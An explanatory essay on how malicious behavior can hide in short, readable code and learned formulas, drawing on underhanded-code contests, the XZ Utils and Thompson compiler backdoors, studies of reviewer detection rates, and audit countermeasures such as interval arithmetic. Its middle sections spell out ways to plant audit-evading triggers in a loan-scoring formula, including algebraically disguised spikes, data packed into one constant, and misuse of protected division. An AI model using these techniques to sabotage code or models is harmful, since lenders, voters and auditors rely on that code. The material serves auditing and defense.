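Emmanuel Colbus won the 2007 Underhanded C Contest with an encryption program whose malicious behavior depends on the time. The program declares a standard function incorrectly, which causes the number of seconds since 1970 to overwrite a setting. According to the contest's results, this turns on a debugging mode during one second in every 256, and the program then writes the encryption key into the encrypted file. The problem disappears when a programmer turns debugging on to look for it.

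Sometimes programmers hide the malicious change in the instructions for building the program. Travis Fisher's vote counter is correct as written, but a setting passed to the compiler changes a standard test for blank spaces into a test for the letter K. Blanks are ignored under the contest's rules, so votes for Kerry would disappear. Wheeler thinks any reviewer who sees the setting would object to it, but someone who reads only the source file won't see it.

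Judges tended to prefer triggers in the data because those don't require access to the machine. But inspection experts told Craver that they couldn't rule out tampering with the computers, since the host country has physical custody of them. A formula that can use only its listed inputs can't read a clock or a log file directly, but the software that supplies those inputs may well be able to.

### Attacks outside the contests

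Wheeler's real example is a 2003 attempt to insert a back door into the kernel, or core, of Linux, which runs on a large share of the world's computers. The attacker used `=` where a reader would expect `==`. The line appeared to check whether a program belonged to user 0, the administrator, but it assigned the program to that user. Developers noticed the change because it was in one copy of the code but not in the main one.

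Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a way to remove the evidence from the source code. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, he explained how to alter a compiler so that it adds a back door whenever it compiles the Unix login program, and adds both alterations whenever it compiles a new version of the compiler. An attacker could then delete the malicious lines from the compiler's source code and build the next compiler with the altered one, which would put the alterations back. Someone reading the source code of the login program or the compiler would find no trace of the back door.

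*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a way to check that a compiler matches its source code. The auditor compiles that source code with a second, independent compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If compilation always gives the same output for the same source, an honest compiler will match the final result bit for bit. A mismatch may indicate tampering. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read that code for anything malicious.

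In 2024, the software engineer Andres Freund discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. He found it while investigating why remote logins took about half a second longer than usual. Someone using the name Jia Tan had planted it after contributing useful work for about two years and becoming one of the project's maintainers. The attacker hid the malicious code in files that looked like test data, and a script extracted it when someone built the software. Part of that script was in the released package but missing from the public repository, where a reviewer would normally look.

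Thompson's compiler and the XZ backdoor both show that auditors have to examine more than readable source code. An auditor of a learned formula also needs to trust the software that evaluates it. A formula without a trigger can still produce a wrong decision if someone has altered the `max` function it uses.

### Authored code and learned code

The contests show that people can hide malicious behavior in 54, 55 or 66 lines of readable code. AlphaEvolve's programs can be several times as long. Keeping a program to a page or two therefore doesn't ensure that a reader will find malicious behavior in it.

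The contests don't show how often reviewers would miss such code, though. The judges knew that every entry was supposed to contain malicious behavior, and no one mixed in harmless programs to test whether reviewers could tell them apart. The Underhanded C Contest also published mainly its winners and runners-up. Wheeler asked for all the entries but had not received them when he wrote his analysis.

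Most of the entries are also in C, which the contest's description calls ideal partly because of "its ability to do horrible things". Many tricks need direct access to memory and would be impossible in a language that allows only arithmetic, but Dolan's trick needs little more than addition, subtraction and a comparison.

The main difference between entries in underhanded-code contests and learned programs is that the entries are written to deceive. An entrant thinks about what a reader will overlook, tries several disguises and submits the best. A symbolic regression run, if nobody has tampered with it, selects formulas for low error and short length. Neither criterion rewards fooling a reader, so a disguise could arise only by chance.

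A preference for short code adds less to this protection than it might seem to. It discourages an extra rule for one reference number, which makes a program longer, but Åkesson's flaw comes from a missing line, Dunphy's from a missing character and Oehrstroem's from missing parentheses. The correct versions are all longer, so selecting for brevity would not remove such flaws, and would slightly favor them if the data never exposed them.

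A search that nobody has tampered with can also create accidental flaws that someone later exploits. Suppose it finds a loan formula that divides income by debt, and every applicant in the training data has some debt. The formula fits those records, but for an applicant with no income and no debt it computes 0/0, which gives NaN, and the program may then approve the loan. An applicant who discovers this can exploit it just like a flaw planted on purpose.

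The contests are more direct evidence about the parts that people write, such as the special operators, the scoring function and the code around a learned formula. They also apply when a supplier edits a program after the search. It is harder to say how far they apply to programs from language models, because these models have learned from human programmers, and their training data may well include the contests and their explanations.

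## How often do reviewers and tools find what is hidden?

The contests don't measure how often malicious code gets past an auditor. Wheeler measured something similar for tools by working out how many of the published entries to the Obfuscated V Contest a few simple checks would expose. Experiments with human reviewers also give detection rates, though for ordinary security mistakes that nobody had tried to disguise.

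### Five checks on 40 vote counters

Wheeler did the study at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government on security. He started with 41 programs and dropped one that seemed to count correctly. After sorting the other 40 by the trick they use, he chose five countermeasures:

1. Run the program with AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports when a program uses memory it shouldn't.
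2. Allow macros only where nothing else would work, and only in a strict format.
3. Ban the lowercase letter l and the capital letter O in names, because they look like 1 and 0.
4. Read the code in an editor that colors comments, and reformat it so that no code can follow a comment on the same line.
5. Compile the program with GCC, a widely used compiler, with many of its warnings turned on.

| Result | Programs |
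|---|---|
| Caught by at least one countermeasure | 30 |
| Missed because of a bug in GCC | 1 |
| Not caught, but likely to make a reader suspicious | 6 |
| Neither caught nor suspicious | 3 |

The bug was in GCC's misleading-indentation warning, which should have flagged a loop that covers more lines than it appears to. Of the last three programs, one checks twice for a lowercase "n" and never for a capital "N", one treats a list of totals as the wrong type of number, and one resets only part of a table. Wheeler thinks better automatic checks could catch the flaws in all three.

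Wheeler concludes that a few simple countermeasures can greatly reduce the risk from underhanded code. But the 75% detection rate is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because he chose the countermeasures after studying the programs. Four of the five match tricks he had already identified. According to his table, 23 programs misuse memory, macros, look-alike characters or comments, and these four countermeasures catch exactly those 23. Wheeler says this is fair because he only wanted to show that simple measures can often work, but the result doesn't show how well they would work against new tricks.

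Wheeler also judged whether some programs would be caught instead of testing them, because he didn't have time to run AddressSanitizer on every program and had no tool to enforce the ban on look-alike characters. The result for colored comments is doubtful for another reason, which is that when he opened the Python program that exploits the double slash, his editor colored the hidden code differently and he didn't notice.

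The figure for GCC is firmer, because its warnings are general-purpose and Wheeler ran them on all 40 programs. They caught 15, or 38%. GCC may catch a smaller share of programs written by present-day attackers, because the entrants wrote theirs in 2004 and couldn't test them against the version Wheeler used, which came out many years later.

The set also contains only nine programs with a trigger, which makes them behave differently on Election Day. The other 31 miscount on any day, so good tests would expose them. GCC caught two of the nine, and the five countermeasures together caught seven. AddressSanitizer can report an error only if the error occurs while the program runs, so an auditor may also have to set the computer's clock to November 2.

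Wheeler wrote one of the two that escaped. It switches to different counting code on Election Day, and he lists it among the six suspicious programs because it repeats so much code. He notes that full test coverage would easily expose it. Coverage tools record which parts of a program the tests have run, so they would flag the Election Day code as untested even if nobody had thought to test that date. They would also flag the instruction in the sabotaged loan program that approves the special reference number.

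Tools caught the programs that most impressed the contest's judges. The three highest-scoring programs in Wheeler's table, with 7.3, 7.0 and 7.0 points out of 10, all set off a GCC warning about the malicious code. The three that escaped every check scored only 5.3, 4.3 and 3.7. A compiler applies its rules to every line, however innocent the line looks, but it has no rule that a vote counter should accept a capital "N". This is a good reason to use both tools and human reviewers.

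### Explanations that were wrong

The contest's organizers published a short explanation of how each program cheats. Wheeler found that four of the explanations were wrong, misleading or incomplete, even though the organizers had studied the programs and knew they were malicious.

One explanation attributed the miscount to a swap of the letter O and the digit 0. The program does contain that swap, but it miscounts because it misuses the remainder operator, which puts every vote into one of two rows of a table. Someone who trusted the explanation could correct the character and leave the real fault in place. For Travis Fisher's program, the published material omitted the compiler setting that makes the attack work. The original command was lost, and Horn supplied a replacement after Wheeler asked. A third explanation read "gets instead of equals", although the program never uses the function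 `gets`. The fourth, for the program Wheeler dropped, described a trick that appears nowhere in the published code.

One of the 30 programs that count as caught may not be malicious either. GCC warned about a strange line in it, but the program didn't seem to give wrong totals when Wheeler ran it.

An auditor should therefore confirm a suspicion by finding an input that produces the wrong result, then check that the repaired program gives the correct result for that input. This is easier for a program that runs on its own than for one that needs a particular computer or compiler setting.

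Wheeler also found the attacks easier to spot as he reviewed more programs, and he suggests training reviewers on examples. He admits that this may be only because the programs were sorted from hardest to easiest.

### What Solidity's developers changed

The developers of Solidity, the language for financial contracts, instead changed the language and its compiler. Shortly before the 2017 contest, they had added warnings about variables with the same names as built-in ones. They learned from the entries that these warnings were incomplete and kept working on them.

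The developers had more trouble with another common trick, which they said was hard to solve by changing the language. Someone can send money to a Solidity contract without running the code that normally handles payments. If the contract keeps its own record of payments, it can then hold more money than the record shows.

They also found that an SMT solver could detect some of the attacks automatically. An SMT solver is a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, such as "the contract pays out more than it received". Someone first has to state the condition, as with a proof.

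Wheeler considers Solidity a good example because its developers could expose many attacks, make others harder and tell reviewers what to look for, even though they couldn't stop all of them. He gives no figures for how many of the contest's entries the improved tools catch.

The same approach would be less effective against many winners of the cryptography contest, because a program that correctly carries out a weak encryption method may contain nothing for a compiler to warn about. Wheeler did not study these entries in detail but concludes that specialists have to review such code in depth. Simpler countermeasures can still help by leaving the specialists more time to examine the encryption method.

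### What human reviewers find

Most experiments on code review use ordinary vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that an attacker could exploit. Researchers plant copies of common mistakes without trying to disguise them. The results therefore show how well people find security faults in general, not underhanded code.

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues had 146 people review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' vacations. Of the reviewers, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers didn't mention security to them. For 80 reviewers, the code contained an SQL injection vulnerability, a well-known flaw that lets a user's text become part of a database command. Fifty-two of them (65%) found it.

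The other 66 reviewers got code that calculates the price of extra vacation days like this:

price = days to buy × multiplier for the employee's level × 10

The code doesn't check that the number of days is positive. An employee who "buys" −5 days gets a negative price, so the company owes the employee money. Only 14 of the 66 reviewers (21%) noticed, although the paper's text gives 18%. The formula is easy to read and has only three factors. It gives the right price for every sensible input, so a reviewer has to think of an input that makes no sense to find the flaw.

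The code also contained an ordinary bug, which about half of each group found, so carelessness doesn't explain the difference between the groups. After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which, and let those who had missed it look again. Of the 80 people who had missed one of the two flaws, 60 still didn't find it.

A second experiment tested whether instructions at the start would work better. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code contained two flaws. An error message wrote sensitive user data to a log, and the code protected passwords with MD5, a method known for years to be unsafe.

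| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Focus on security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Focus on security, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Focus on security, with a 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but its count of 28 reviewers out of 41 gives 68%.)

Asking reviewers to focus on security made a large difference, but adding a checklist made no significant further difference. This is surprising because the researchers had tailored the short checklist to this code and its flaws. Even with that checklist, more than half of the reviewers missed the log flaw.

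Inattention explained only some of the misses. Reviewers who missed the MD5 flaw despite being asked to focus on security mostly blamed a lack of knowledge or experience. The only person to find the log flaw without being asked to look for security problems worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about such leaks. Two security engineers reviewed the code before the experiment, and each found both flaws. Two people are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the result fits Wheeler's advice to use specialists.

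Several reviewers should find more flaws than one reviewer would, though perhaps not as many as they would if their chances were independent. If each reviewer had a 61% chance of finding the MD5 flaw, independently of the others, a team of three would miss it only 6% of the time. But people with similar training often lack the same knowledge, so if one reviewer doesn't know that MD5 is unsafe, the others may not know either.

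The rates for reviewers who focus on security are more relevant to an audit, since an auditor is already looking for trouble. They may overstate how often auditors would find a fault in underhanded code, whose author has tried to make it look innocent, and understate how often they would find a crude trigger, such as an extra line with a 19-digit reference number. In both experiments, volunteers reviewed unfamiliar code online, and most people who opened the study pages never finished, so the rates may not match those of a paid audit.

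### Why seeing the formula may not help

A code reviewer is looking for faults, but a loan officer who uses a model has to notice its mistakes while doing other work. In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Wortman Vaughan, people who could see the model's workings were worse at noticing its mistakes than people who couldn't.

The model was a linear formula for apartment prices in New York. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for how unusual it is for an apartment to have more bathrooms than bedrooms. Near the end of the first experiment, the researchers showed all 1,250 participants an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, then an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's prices for both were much too high.

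For the first of these apartments, people with no model gave the best estimates, and people who saw the formula gave the worst. For the second, people who saw the formula were again closer to the model's inflated price than those who saw only the prediction, even though the cause of the mistake was on their screen. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, had much the same result.

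In a third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a message pointed out the unusual apartments to some participants, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula nearly disappeared. The disadvantage probably arose because people who studied the formula paid less attention to the apartment.

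These participants were members of the public pricing apartments, not auditors. An auditor would ask whether $350,000 per bathroom was reasonable. Nobody asked the participants that kind of question, and they might have answered it well. Still, the last two experiments suggest two easy precautions. An auditor can write down the right decision for a set of cases before reading the formula, and have a computer pick out the unusual cases first.

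### False alarms

A detection rate means little without a false alarm rate, since a reviewer who called every program malicious would catch every attack. Wheeler didn't test his countermeasures on programs without hidden attacks. Many of the 40 programs triggered GCC warnings about mistakes unrelated to the attack, such as a missing header file. He didn't count these as detections, because a programmer could fix the mistakes and leave the attack in place. But an auditor who doesn't know where the attack is would have to investigate every warning.

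The two experiments on code review can't show how often reviewers report vulnerabilities in code that has none, because every reviewer got code with a vulnerability in it. An older experiment, in which thirty developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, offers a hint. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that didn't exist. None found all seven, and more experience didn't necessarily make a reviewer better.

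False alarms matter most when hidden behavior is rare. Suppose one program in 1,000 is malicious, and a reviewer catches 75% of malicious programs but wrongly flags 5% of benign ones. For every 1,000 programs, the reviewer will raise about 50 false alarms on average, and fewer than 2% of all alarms will be real. If the programs are five-line loan rules, someone can check every flagged program in an afternoon. Checking programs of several hundred lines, like those AlphaEvolve writes, could take weeks, and people may start to ignore the alarms.

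Judging a language model as a code reviewer requires the same two rates. None of these studies tested such a reviewer, although some systems that evolve programs, such as the one described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, already rely on AI reviewers. A model that scores well on ordinary vulnerabilities might still miss a disguised one.

The old contest entries would make a poor test too, because their explanations have been online for years and a model may have learned them in training. A better test would mix new, carefully disguised attacks with benign programs of the same kind. A model should get credit only when it identifies the harmful code, as Wheeler did with GCC. Otherwise, it could score well by pointing to a harmless oddity, like the swapped O and 0 that misled the contest's organizers.

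## Can a short formula hide anything?

The reviewers in these experiments had 140 to 160 lines of code to read. A learned formula may fit on one line, so an auditor can look at every symbol. Most of the contest tricks need more room, but a short formula can still contain a trigger or store a surprising amount of information in the digits of its constants. It can also give a different result on a computer than on paper.

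### A narrow spike

Suppose a supplier adds this term to the lender's score, with income in thousands of dollars:

```
1000 × exp(−((income − 43.217) / 0.001)²)
```

An applicant who reports an income of exactly $43,217 gets 1,000 extra points. One dollar away, the bonus is 368 points, and three dollars away it is 0.12. The bonus is at least one point only within $2.63 of $43,217. If a tester draws incomes at random between $0 and $200,000, about one in 38,000 will fall in that range, so a million tests should hit it about 26 times.

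Making the spike depend on a second input makes it much harder to detect with random tests. If the bonus also requires a particular debt, with the same one-dollar width, and debts range from $0 to $100,000, only one random test in about 920 million triggers it.

The single-input term adds 11 nodes to the nine-node loan rule, and anyone who reads it sees the number 43.217. Algebra can hide that number. Multiplying out the square and moving the factor of 1000 into the exponent gives:

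```
exp(−1,000,000 × income² + 86,434,000 × income − 1,867,709,082.09)
```

The formula no longer shows the target income or the size of the bonus. A careful reader can still recover the target by dividing the second constant by twice the first, and constants this large look odd beside the 2 and the 20 in the loan rule. If the auditor rounds all three constants to three significant digits, the exponent never rises above −3,760,000, and the term is effectively zero for every applicant. Rounding the original version only moves the target to $43,200, so a saboteur who expects rounding has reason to use that version, which is easier to read.

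Division can produce a spike with even fewer symbols. The term 0.001 / (income − 43.217) adds six nodes, including the plus sign. It gives 100 points to someone one cent above the target and takes 100 points from someone one cent below. Such a term doesn't prove sabotage, because searches that nobody has tampered with produce them too. Pennachin, Looks and de Vasconcelos (2010) warn in *Robust Symbolic Regression with Affine Arithmetic* that evolved formulas can approach infinity between the training points, where the training error isn't measured.

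### A list of decisions inside one constant

A single constant can hold many target values. For example, 0.374291 stores 37, 42 and 91 as successive pairs of digits. The first two digits give 37. Multiplying by 100 and dropping the whole part leaves 0.4291, which gives 42, and repeating the step leaves 0.91, which gives 91. A constant with more digits could store more numbers.

Steven Piantadosi turned this idea into a smooth formula in 2018. According to Marginal Revolution's *A One Parameter Equation That Can Exactly Fit Any Scatter Plot* (2018), his formula can match any set of points as closely as desired through the choice of one constant. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, explains the construction with this version:

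```
sin²(2^(x × t) × arcsin(√α))
```

Here x is the position in the list (0, 1, 2 and so on), t is the number of bits set aside for each value, and α is the constant that holds the data. Multiplying by 2^t moves the next value to the front, just as multiplying by 100 did in the decimal example. The sine then drops the whole part, because adding complete turns to an angle doesn't change its sine.

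With t = 2 and α = 0.9994, the formula gives these results:

| x | Result | Decision if above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9994 | yes |
| 1 | 0.0096 | no |
| 2 | 0.146 | no |
| 3 | 1.000 | yes |

Rounding α to 0.99 changes the four decisions to yes, no, yes, no. The example uses two bits for each yes or no because the sine makes decoding less exact. Boué's error bound is π/2^(t−1), about six times that of the version that reads off digits.

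The eight-bit version of the formula simplifies to sin(C × 256^x)², because arcsin(√α) is a constant, C, and 2^(8x) equals 256^x. The simplified formula has seven nodes however long the list is, two fewer than the loan rule.

The length is in the constant instead. Boué stores 50 values of 8 bits each, which takes 400 bits, or about 120 decimal digits. *spfit*, a software package by eliocamp, fits a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide with one constant of about 1,690 digits. Neither method learns anything from the data. When Boué encoded 95 daily values of a stock index and extended the formula past them, its predictions became random. But a saboteur who only wants to store a list of favored applicants doesn't need the formula to predict anything.

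Ordinary software can't run these long versions. Its usual number format, double precision, has 53 significant bits, enough for only six 8-bit values, so Boué had to use a special library for longer numbers. An auditor should therefore object to a 120-digit constant or such a library, but a 16-digit constant doesn't stand out, because numerical fitting routinely produces them.

### How much a formula can carry

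Counting gives a firm limit on this kind of storage. If a formula has n symbols of b possible kinds, there are at most b^n ways to choose them. Each constant with p bits can take 2^p values. With c constants, the whole formula can therefore carry at most

```
n × log2(b) + c × p bits
```

A formula with 15 symbols, each chosen from 16 kinds, and three 64-bit constants can carry at most 15 × 4 + 3 × 64 = 252 bits. Whatever the decoding method, some lists of 253 yes-or-no decisions can't be encoded, because there are more such lists than formulas of this size. With 10-bit constants, the limit falls to 90 bits. A network with 1,000 32-bit weights has a limit of 32,000 bits.

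The true capacity is lower than this limit, because many formulas compute the same thing and the intended rule takes up some of the bits. The limit also assumes that the auditor knows what each symbol means, so a custom operator that contains a table has to be counted at its full size, including the table.

Some symbolic regression programs already measure formulas this way. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) counts the classical formula for kinetic energy, m × v × v / 2, as 13.6 bits, with 12 bits for six symbols of four kinds and log2(3), or 1.6, for the constant 2. By the same method, the loan rule takes about 20 bits, and the 19-digit reference number in the sabotaged rule takes 63 bits by itself. A node count doesn't show this difference.

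A formula within the 90-bit limit can still do harm, because the limit only restricts how much arbitrary information the formula contains, and a trigger that is easy to describe needs very few bits. November 2 is day 306 of an ordinary year, and 306 fits in nine bits, so a formula that receives the date could miscount votes on Election Day. Large numbers can also be easy to describe. For example, 2^62 takes only three symbols, so a supplier who can choose an accomplice's reference number could use 2^62 as the trigger.

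Suitable operators make such triggers even shorter. *Operators*, a list of the functions available in PySR, includes `greater(x, y)`, which returns 1 if x is larger than y and 0 otherwise. Adding 1000 × greater(1, debt) to the score takes six nodes and approves almost anyone who owes less than $1,000. But simple triggers are also the easiest to test. For example, trying every day of the year takes 366 tests.

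### When the computer gets a different answer

Stephen Dolan's warhead detector exploited the way computers round large numbers. In 1988, Siegfried Rump published a single expression that shows how much rounding can matter:

```
333.75y⁶ + x²(11x²y² − y⁶ − 121y⁴ − 2) + 5.5y⁸ + x/(2y)
```

He evaluated it at x = 77617 and y = 33096. For these values, x² is exactly equal to 5.5y² + 1 (both are 6,024,398,689). Substituting 5.5y² + 1 for x² turns the middle part into −5.5y⁸ − 333.75y⁶ − 2. The two large terms cancel against the rest of the expression, leaving x/(2y) − 2, or about −0.827.

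A computer doesn't see this cancellation coming. It calculates 5.5y⁸ as a number with 37 digits, keeps about 16 of them in double precision, and loses the 2 entirely. Results from several machines and precisions appear in *Making the case for rational numbers ("Rump example")*, in a post by John D. Cook (2019) and in *Reproducing Rump's example*:

| Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|
| IBM mainframe, single, double and extended precision | 1.1726 each time |
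| Modern computer, single precision | −1.86 × 10³⁰ |
| Modern computer, double precision | −1.18 × 10²¹ |
| 120 bits | 1.1726 |
| 122 bits | −0.8274 |
| Exact | −0.8274 |

The mainframe's answer, 1.1726, is x/(2y), but the correct answer is x/(2y) − 2, which is negative. If a lender approved every score of zero or more, it would approve this applicant using the mainframe's answer and refuse them using the correct one. Repeating the calculation with more digits, a natural check, did not reveal the error on the mainframe because all three precisions gave 1.1726.

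Modern machines give an absurd result instead, which is easier to notice. But Loh and Walster (2002), in *Rump's Example Revisited*, rearranged the expression so that it again gives the plausible wrong answer under the current standard for computer arithmetic. A rearranged version in Stinckwich's *Rump Example* also gives 1.1726 in double precision. Two mathematically equal formulas can therefore give different results on a computer, and *A remarkable example of catastrophic cancellation unraveled* (2002) reports that even the same expression gives different values on different hardware. An auditor has to test the formula in the same form the lender will use, and on the same kind of machine.

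A much shorter expression has the same problem. *Numerical examples* for CADNA, a tool that tracks rounding errors, includes 9x⁴ − y⁴ + 2y² at the ordinary five-digit inputs x = 10864 and y = 18817. The exact value is 1, but double precision gives 2. The formula has only 15 nodes and no constant larger than 9, so limiting length and the size of constants doesn't prevent the error. CADNA detects it by marking results that have no reliable digits.

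### Division that never fails

Some symbolic regression software changes the meaning of the operators. During a search, many random formulas divide by zero or take the logarithm of a negative number. To keep the search going, the software replaces division and the logarithm with "protected" versions that always return a number.

gplearn's *Introduction to GP* lists the replacements in that Python package. Division returns 1 if the denominator is between −0.001 and 0.001. The logarithm ignores a minus sign and returns 0 for very small values, and the square root also ignores a minus sign. According to gplearn's *API reference*, the name for protected division is simply `div`, so a reader who doesn't consult the manual will take it for the usual operation. The convention also varies, since the R package rgp (2017) returns 0 after a division by zero.

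Suppose a learned rule approves applicants whose income is at least twice their debt, and it computes income / debt with both amounts in thousands of dollars. Someone who earns $50,000 and owes $2 has a ratio of 25,000 and is approved. If they pay off the debt, gplearn's division returns 1, and the rule rejects them.

A saboteur can use the same behavior on purpose:

```
1000 × (1 − debt × (1 / debt))
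```

In ordinary algebra, debt × (1 / debt) is 1, so the term is zero. In gplearn, when an applicant has no debt, the division returns 1, the product is 0, and the applicant gets a bonus of 1,000 points. An auditor who first simplifies the formula, by hand or with algebra software, deletes this trigger without noticing it. That is harmful only if the lender runs the original formula instead of the simplified one.

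Searches find such gaps even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Dick (2017), in *Interval Arithmetic and Interval-Aware Operators for Genetic Programming*, says that evolutionary search tends to exploit protected operators to fit the training data, which makes the resulting formulas less accurate on new data. In one experiment, he used a search to recover x₁ to the power x₂ from 20 random points between 0 and 1. Several runs found exp(log(x₁) × x₂) or something very close to it. That formula is correct except at x₁ = 0, where the logarithm is undefined and there was no training point. With gplearn's logarithm, the formula would return 1 there, but the correct answer is 0 for any positive x₂.

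### Restrictions and what they cost

Rounding the constants is the restriction that loses the least, because noisy data justify only a few digits. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, shows how to calculate how many. Coarser constants take fewer bits to write down but fit the data worse. The step size between allowed values that best balances the two is √(12/I), where I measures how quickly the fit worsens as the constant changes.

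For the debt rule found earlier, 2.08 × max(0, debt − 20.5), the eight records justify specifying the first constant in steps of about 0.08 and the second in steps of about 0.5. Each constant therefore needs only five or six bits, but the software stores 53. Rounding the rule to 2.1 × max(0, debt − 20.5) raises its error from 0.40 to 0.43. More precise measurements would justify more digits, so a physicist with excellent data has to leave more room for hidden information than a lender does. AI Feynman 2.0 already tries replacing fitted constants with zero, whole numbers or simple fractions, and keeps a rounded formula unless another is both simpler and more accurate.

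Limiting the operators blocks particular tricks. Without sine, the one-constant formula no longer works in its short form. Removing sine also helps the auditor because no general procedure can decide whether two formulas with sine are equal. `mod`, which PySR also offers, must also be removed because it can drop the whole part of a number just as well. With only subtraction and multiplication, the same decoding requires repeating z → 4z(1 − z). Each repetition uses z twice, so it roughly doubles the formula's size. Reaching the second 8-bit value takes eight repetitions and 1,531 nodes.

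How much of a drawback this is depends on the data. The debt records need `max` for their sharp bend, and many physical laws can't be written without division. One compromise replaces a / b with a / √(1 + b²), the "analytic quotient" that *Interaction-Transformation Evolutionary Algorithm for Symbolic Regression* (2019) mentions as an alternative to protected division. It never divides by zero and is close to a / b when b is large, but it gives about 35 for 50 / 1.

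Interval arithmetic checks a formula over whole ranges of inputs. Suppose income lies between 0 and 200 and debt between 0 and 100. Then debt − 20 lies between −20 and 80, the `max` raises the lower end to 0, doubling gives 0 to 160, and the score lies between −160 and 200. Adding the 1,000-point spike raises the upper limit to 1,200, and the auditor can ask how any applicant could score that much. The six-node spike and the term with debt × (1 / debt) both fail this check because their denominators can be zero. If the software also rounds every interval outward, Rump's expression produces an enormous interval instead of a plausible number.

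Keijzer (2003), in *Improving Symbolic Regression with Interval Arithmetic and Linear Scaling*, proposed this check as a replacement for protected operators. It is conservative, so it rejects some harmless formulas. Pennachin and colleagues give the example of 1 / (1 + x × x) with x between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that the two x's are equal, so its range for x × x extends down to −4 and it flags a possible division by zero. Pennachin and colleagues instead use affine arithmetic, which keeps track of which quantities depend on each other and usually gives tighter ranges.

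In Dick's experiment, the interval check slowed learning on the training data because it rejected so many candidates, but the final formulas did better on new data. It also ruled out exp(log(x₁) × x₂), which is correct everywhere except on one edge. Pennachin and colleagues describe an application to estimating plankton from satellite measurements, where the check slightly worsened the fit to the training data but prevented extreme errors elsewhere. So the loss of accuracy seems to be small, at least on problems with few inputs.

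The guarantee covers only the declared input ranges, so the software around the formula has to reject any input outside them, including NaN, the value that let fake warheads through in the 2015 contest. An interval check can also miss a small bonus. If the spike adds 10 points instead of 1,000, the upper limit rises only from 200 to 210, which is easy to overlook but enough to approve someone with a score of 20.

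These restrictions all allow a rule that gives 10 extra points to applicants with no debt. Such a rule needs only small constants and simple operators, and its output stays in a normal range. Rounding does make the rule easier to find by testing. If a formula compares an input directly with a 10-bit constant, the constant has only 1,024 possible values, and a tester can try inputs on both sides of each one.

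## Which languages let a machine check every program?

The interval check works on any formula made of simple operators, but it rejects some harmless formulas. An auditor would prefer a checker that takes any model and any property, such as "nobody with fewer than 30 points gets a loan", and always gives the right answer. Such a checker can exist for models written in some languages, but not for those written in ordinary programming languages.

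### Rice's theorem

*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) proves that if some programs have a particular behavior and others lack it, no single method can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program has it. The theorem covers only behavior, so a machine can still check properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than 50 lines or contains a particular reference number.

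The usual proof starts from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program eventually stops or runs forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do this for every program. The survey *Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) sketches the argument. If there were such a method, someone could use it to write a program D that reads a program's text, determines whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it ran forever, which is a contradiction.

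Now suppose a checker could tell whether any loan program ever approves someone with no income. Take any program P and write this loan program:

```
run P
approve every applicant
```

The program passes the check exactly when P runs forever, because it gives nobody a loan until P stops and then gives everybody one. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Changing the program's second line extends the argument to other properties.

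Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it does not rule out a proof about a particular program. Rice notes that special methods will exist for particular functions. Poonen points out that no single yes-or-no question is undecidable in this sense, because one of two trivial programs, "print yes" and "print no", answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

Proofs about particular programs have a limit too. For any reasonable set of mathematical axioms, some programs never misbehave, but this can't be proved from those axioms. A lender is unlikely to come across such a program by accident, and an auditor can refuse any program that comes without a proof.

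The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so a checker could in principle go through them all. But one megabyte of memory has 2^8,000,000 possible states, a number with about 2.4 million digits.

The practical response is to restrict the language. The table starts with the least restricted language. The classes aren't fully nested. For example, a formula with sine can't sort a list.

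| Language | What a machine can decide for every program | Worst-case cost | What the language can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| General programs | No property of behavior that only some programs have | No method exists | Anything a computer can compute |
| Programs with bounded loops | That it stops, and its result on any one input | Beyond any real computer | Almost any practical procedure, such as sorting |
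| Formulas with sine | Not even whether the result is ever negative | No method exists | Physical laws, waves and cycles |
| Polynomials | Any statement about real numbers that uses arithmetic and comparisons | Doubly exponential | Smooth relationships between a few inputs |
| Loop-free programs on fixed-size inputs | Any property of inputs and outputs | Exponential | Any function of those inputs, if the program can be long enough |
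| Tree ensembles | Whether any input gets a given decision | Exponential | Complicated patterns in tables |
| Single decision trees | The exact inputs that lead to each decision | Proportional to the size of the list of leaves | Simple patterns in tables, and some control tasks |

### Loops that must end

In 1967, Meyer and Ritchie, in *The complexity of loop programs*, described a language with only five instructions. A program can copy a number, add one to it, set it to zero, begin a loop and end a loop. The number of repetitions is fixed when the loop begins, so the program can't extend a loop from inside. This one, for example, doubles X and stops:

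```
LOOP X
  X = X + 1
END
```

Every program in this language stops, yet the language can compute the xth prime number or the xth digit of many familiar constants. Its programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions, and finding a function outside this class takes some care.

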